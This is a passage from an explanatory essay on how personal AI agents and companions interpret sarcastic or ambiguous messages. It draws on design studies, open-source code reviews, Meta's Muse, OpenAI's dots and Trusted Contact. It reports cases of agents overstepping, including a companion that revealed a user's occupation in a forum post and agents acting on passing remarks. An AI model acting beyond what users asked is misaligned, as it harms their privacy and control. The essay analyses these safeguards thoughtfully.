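Companies are releasing agents without those figures, so designers have to choose rules for acting on messages before anyone knows how often the agents will misread a message. Design sessions, published code and companies' product pages show which rules people have chosen and why, but rarely how well the rules work.

### What practitioners would do about Peter

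Wang and colleagues invented Peter's message and Alice's outburst for 13 online design sessions with 26 people who build AI products in the United States. Each two-hour session paired someone in an engineering role with someone in a design role, and each pair picked one of six scenes. The two scenes not yet described show a cooking robot grabbing the spatula from a man on a date and a self-driving car braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't crossing. The pairs listed what the people in the scene might be thinking and how an AI could find out, then drew a storyboard in which the AI responded well.

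Two pairs chose Peter. Both had the chatbot compare his message with how he usually talks to it and behaves when he gets home, which would give it some of the background a friend has. Both also replaced the original chatbot's phone call with a question. One pair then had it check its reading and planned response with him before doing anything. The other had it ask what might cheer him up, and gave it a robot body that could play his favourite music, tell a joke or dance.

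The pair with the dancing robot also wanted a camera that would notice wine bottles, dirty dishes and clothes on the floor. A system could easily over-read these signs, because a man who had friends round the night before would leave the same mess.

The sessions can't show what an agent should do when it is unsure. The scene described Peter as "exhausted and sarcastic", and the storyboard template required the AI to interpret his message correctly, so nobody had to design for the possibility that he meant what he said. One pair did suggest a third reading, that he was testing the chatbot.

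Wang and colleagues concluded from the sessions that an AI that infers what people are thinking should take account of the social setting, follow changes in people's states of mind, and allow for differences between individuals. The pair with the cooking robot, for instance, redesigned it as a small tablet that chimes to ask whether it should help, so that it wouldn't interrupt the date. One of Alice's pairs gave the family assistant a timer so that it would wait a few minutes before asking how everything was going. A designer from the same session pointed out that some people shout when angry and others go quiet, so an agent can't judge everyone's anger by volume.

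The researchers told participants to ignore practical limits while they drew, and many later doubted their own designs. One engineer thought that inferring someone's state of mind would almost require "a whole history of somebody's life". Others questioned whether a company could process that much data and still protect privacy, or whether such inferences could ever be accurate. A designer expected people to opt out of constant observation, and an engineer thought the idea would be harder to sell than a phone with a better camera.

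Wang and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, in which a product could use the signals it already receives, make a small adjustment, and learn from how the person responds. For Peter, that could be a sympathetic reply and a question, neither of which needs a camera.

### Intentions merely mentioned

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, four were assistants, one served both purposes and three were components for other agents. One of the assistants, GAIA, acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, not for intentions the user merely mentioned. If a user says "I really should see the dentist", GAIA can remember it but should not start booking. It can act on "Remind me on Thursday to ring the dentist" because that is an explicit request for a reminder.

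Under this rule, an agent judges whether someone asked for anything, which is easier than judging what they meant. The rule would prevent over-reading, such as booking flights after "We could maybe go to Lisbon in May". It would be less effective against literal errors and wouldn't help with Dan's "cancel the whole trip", which is an explicit instruction even if he is joking. It would also make an agent miss some indirect requests.

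GAIA's developers wrote the rule as an instruction to the model, which the model may not follow. Sentient, another assistant, has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours regardless of the model's output. Feng and colleagues found this difference between instructions and enforced limits throughout the projects. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the model has to produce an exact marker to stay silent, and almost anything else it writes goes to the user's phone. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which nothing goes out unless the model actively chooses to send it.

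Some of these systems also have to interpret hedges or silence. When an assistant called Leon makes a suggestion, a model judges whether the user's reply is a refusal, and if so Leon makes similar suggestions less often. Feng and colleagues point out that the model could misread "maybe later" in either direction, so Leon might drop a useful reminder or keep offering an unwanted one. A companion called Miru uses a model prompted to treat silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. It could wrongly conclude that a user who spent the day in meetings is upset with it. Because the researchers read the code without running it, they can't say how often such mistakes happen.

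They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had briefly mentioned her regret about a school she never attended. Later, after a timer activated it, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked. She was moved that it had remembered. GAIA's rule would have prevented this search. But she could easily have ignored the search, whereas an application to the school in her name would have been much harder to undo. A looser rule could let an agent look things up after a passing remark but require a request before it contacts anyone.

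### Asking for permission

The large companies' agents rely more on permission prompts. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its personal agent checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Users can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, and can see everything it has done and plans to do. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user.

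Meta also advertises that Muse can "act on details that person only mentioned once", which is almost the opposite of GAIA's rule. One of its examples is remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party. This helps if the host once mentioned a friend's nut allergy. But if she once joked that she was allergic to Kevin, Muse might leave him off the list. It would ask before sending the invitations, but permission prompts show what an agent is about to do, so a missing name would be harder for her to notice.

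OpenAI's agents, called dots, are similar. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI in December 2026, says they "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots also work through Slack and Microsoft Teams. They are likely to encounter a lot of sarcasm there.

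With a permission prompt, an agent that misreads a message can't cancel anything until a person agrees. The prompt works better if it includes the agent's evidence. "Cancel the trip?" could seem sensible, but "Cancel the trip, because Dan said so after hearing that Priya has never seen *Jaws*?" makes the mistake obvious.

People may also approve requests without reading them, as Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, and that Anthropic describes a resulting "approval fatigue". A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. To measure inattention, researchers would need to know how often users approved requests they should have refused.

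Too many prompts can still defeat their purpose. Suppose an agent plans 50 actions in a day, five of them based on misreadings, and two of those five would do serious harm. Its user reads ten prompts carefully and approves the rest without looking. If the agent asks about all 50, she will catch one of the five mistakes on average and has only about a 4% chance of catching both serious ones. If it asks only about the ten actions with the most at stake, she will catch both, although three minor mistakes will go through. The agent can choose those ten without knowing which messages were jokes, because cancelling a holiday is a serious step however Dan meant his message.

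Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose counting this burden when comparing personal agents. Their score is

AOI = *U* − λ*P*,

where *U* is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1, *P* is the work of supervising it, and λ sets how much that work counts. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent scores 0.6 for value and 0.3 for supervision, for a total of 0.3. If fewer prompts reduced its value to 0.55 and the supervision to 0.1, the total would rise to 0.45.

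The score correctly penalizes needless questions, but it measures rare disasters poorly. *U* can't fall below −1 however much harm an agent does, while supervision can lower the score without limit, so a designer who relied on it could conclude that asking constant questions is worse than ruining someone's life.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature involves the more serious decision of whether to tell someone outside the conversation that a user may be in danger. The feature began rolling out in May, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The table's last two columns list the errors each step is likely to prevent and those it leaves.

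| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who must be an adult, chooses one other adult | Alerts to someone the user fears or distrusts | Everyone who never sets it up |
| The contact accepts within a week | Alerts to someone who doesn't want the role | A contact who is asleep, or has since fallen out with the user |
| Automated systems look for signs of serious danger | Reviewers reading every conversation | Sincere messages in mild or joking words |
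| ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them | Alerts that come as a complete surprise | People who hide their distress once they are warned |
| Trained reviewers assess the situation, aiming to take less than an hour | Alerts about obvious exaggerations | Jokes that only a friend would recognise, and danger within the hour |
| The contact gets a brief notice without any chat details | Exposure of the user's private words | A contact who can't judge the words for themselves |

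Users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves. This protects people whose friendships change, but it also lets someone in danger turn off the safeguard. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether removing the contact would stop a review already under way.

The warning to the user lets someone like Peter explain himself and lets someone in trouble call a friend first. Human review should then remove many of the remaining false alarms. The detector flagged about 509 of 10,000 messages like Peter's, and only 9.5 of those 509 were sincere. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the flagged jokes and passed on 90% of the sincere messages, contacts would receive nearly 60 notices, about 15% of them correct, compared with 2% without review. But the reviewers would also dismiss about one sincere message that the detector had caught, and they couldn't recover any that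 it had missed.

The people who could best interpret a message don't see it. Peter's friend knows that he says "Kill me now!!" every Thursday, but is told only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. Reviewers can read the message but don't know about his habit. OpenAI limits the notice to protect privacy, which is reasonable because a user may have told ChatGPT things that they would never tell a friend. OpenAI could improve this by letting users decide in advance whether the notice may quote the message that caused it.

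Even so, a mistaken notice would usually do much less harm than a mistaken police visit. The friend can ring Peter and ask what happened, and if he is in danger, he will be talking to someone he chose. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to helplines and emergency services. ChatGPT still directs people to those when appropriate, so nobody in immediate danger has to wait for the review to get help.

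### Do something reversible

The practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study generally preferred suggestions to direct action, and several said they wanted to avoid a mistake the AI couldn't undo. Three pairs had the trip planner propose other dates or itineraries instead of booking. But two of the pairs who designed for the burned-out woman had her smart home turn itself off.

This is a good default, but some actions only look reversible. Alice's husband may not be able to buy the limited-edition china again. One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed asked for changes after her companion revealed her occupation in a forum post, but deleting the post wouldn't make people who had read it forget her occupation.

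Waiting can be irreversible too. If the refund on Dan's trip expires at midnight, doing nothing could cost the friends their money, and a person about to attempt suicide could die while the agent waits. A rule that favors reversible actions should count waiting as an action and require the agent to check whether anyone could undo its effects. A possible death is a strong reason to respond quickly, but not always to call the police, because the agent can reply to the person directly.

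### Ask first

Asking a question prevents many mistakes, but it can also embarrass someone. The pairs who worked on the trip planner noticed this when they considered why Lily was quiet. In one storyboard, the planner inferred from her medical information that she was reluctant to go, then suggested plans that would suit her better. The designer realised that the planner couldn't explain the suggestion to her friends without revealing her condition, and worried that it would "have to lie in a way in order to be transparent".

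The planner could avoid this by offering everyone two alternatives without giving a reason, or by asking Lily privately whether the dates suit her. Neither requires a lie, and because both ask about the plan rather than her state of mind, she can turn it down without explaining herself. Asking about plans also keeps a hint deniable. Sally's agent could safely ask her whether she wants the evening kept free, but asking Harry what he meant by his etchings would ruin the ambiguity that lets them stay friends.

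The practitioners gave the assistant a timer because Alice might snap at it if it questioned her while she was picking up her broken china. Waiting a few minutes would be sensible there because nothing was urgent. If a message could be about suicide, the assistant should ask immediately, even if the question is awkward.

Repeated questions also tire people, so an agent's questions should fit naturally into the conversation. Whether or not Peter was joking, his chatbot could write "That sounds like an awful day. Are you OK?", as a friend might.

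### Keep guesses out of lasting memory

If an agent stores a wrong guess about one message as a fact, the guess can affect how it reads later messages. GAIA's prompts treat the user's own statements as evidence and exclude the assistant's claims, so that the assistant's guesses aren't stored as facts about the user. Miru stores the impressions its model forms from conversation, including ones the user has never confirmed. If Miru took Peter literally on Monday, it might record that he is suicidal and then use that record to interpret his next harmless complaint.

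The objection is that an agent needs memory to understand people, because it can't learn that Dan jokes about cancelling things if it forgets every joke. One solution is to remember what he wrote and later confirmed, such as "Dan wrote 'cancel the trip' and then said he was joking", but not a general conclusion about his character. The agent can also give temporary information an expiry date, as GAIA does.

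Another solution is to wait for more evidence. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaMem-v3* when they built user profiles from social media activity to test personal agents. An explicit action, such as a like, counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, counted for half a point. A lasting preference needed at least 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term interest, such as a coming trip, needed only three points.

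Giving each message one point and making a lasting record at 20 points works for hobbies but not for figures of speech. Peter says "Kill me now!!" every Thursday, so an agent that took him literally would have a lasting record of suicidal wishes after 20 weeks. Repetition strengthens a conclusion only if the agent's mistakes differ from one message to the next. In a real emergency, waiting for 20 messages would be far too slow, but an agent can act on a guess immediately without storing it as a lasting fact.

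Users should also be able to correct what an agent has stored. Meta lets people tell Muse to "forget" specific things, but people can only do this if they know what it has concluded. Feng and colleagues found that forgotten information may not be erased immediately, or at all. GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside current ones, and Leon marks records as deleted at once but permanently removes them only after a set period. Feng and colleagues argue that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves and actions that affect people outside the conversation.

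### Have a person review outside reports

Reports to the police, an employer or a relative can do serious harm, so it is reasonable to require a person to check them first. The reviewer may recognise a joke that a model took literally, and the reviewer's employer can be held responsible for the decision. But human reviewers can also disagree about what messages mean, as they did at OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge chats.

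Review also means that a stranger reads private conversations, which conflicts with the strongest privacy protections. In September 2026 Meta announced a version of Muse that would encrypt a user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds. Meta's staff then couldn't review an alarming message unless the user shared it. A user who wants both this privacy and someone to be alerted could choose a friend in advance for the agent to contact directly, but then no reviewer would catch the agent's mistakes.

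A company could expose less private information by showing reviewers only the alarming message and the conversation just before it, with names removed. But reviewers often need context to recognize a joke, so they will make more mistakes if they see less of it. They might start with a short extract and ask for more only when it could change their decision.

### When someone else wrote the message

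The rule "ask the person first" doesn't make clear whom to ask when a third person sent the message. The sender knows what the message meant, but someone else may have the right to decide what happens next.

| Message | Who knows what it meant | Who should decide | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: "This is why we can't have nice things" | Alice | Her husband, who bought the china | Her husband |
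| Dan: "Cancel the whole trip" | Dan | All four friends | The group |
| A guest: "I might be able to make Friday" | The guest | The host | The host |

If the agent asks Alice's husband, her birthday present stays secret, and he can leave the order alone. In the group chat, the agent should ask whether the friends want to give up their bookings, because even if Dan is serious, his message doesn't entitle it to cancel everyone else's holiday. The host can decide whether to press the guest for an answer, and can press her more tactfully than the agent could, since she may not know that an agent is reading her messages.

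A user who is asked about a message may misread it too. People often misjudge the tone of their friends' emails, so a user's confirmation that a message was sarcastic is only a second opinion. If the answer matters and the user doesn't know it, the agent can offer to help them ask the sender. It shouldn't contact the sender without permission, because that would reveal that it had read the message and that the user was unsure about it.

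Agents could also ask one another. One pair in Wang and colleagues' study had the self-driving car ask pedestrians' phone assistants whether their owners were about to cross. An engineer who worked on this scene warned that sharing such personal information would have very serious privacy implications. Wu and colleagues imagine two people's agents arranging a meeting by exchanging the times that suit each person. Such an exchange works for facts that people are happy to share, but Dan's agent may also be guessing whether he was joking, and Dan may not want it to explain his remarks to his friends.

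Sometimes the agent shouldn't ask anyone. If a wife writes "Maybe we should get a divorce" to her husband, he can read the message himself, and his agent should leave the couple to talk.
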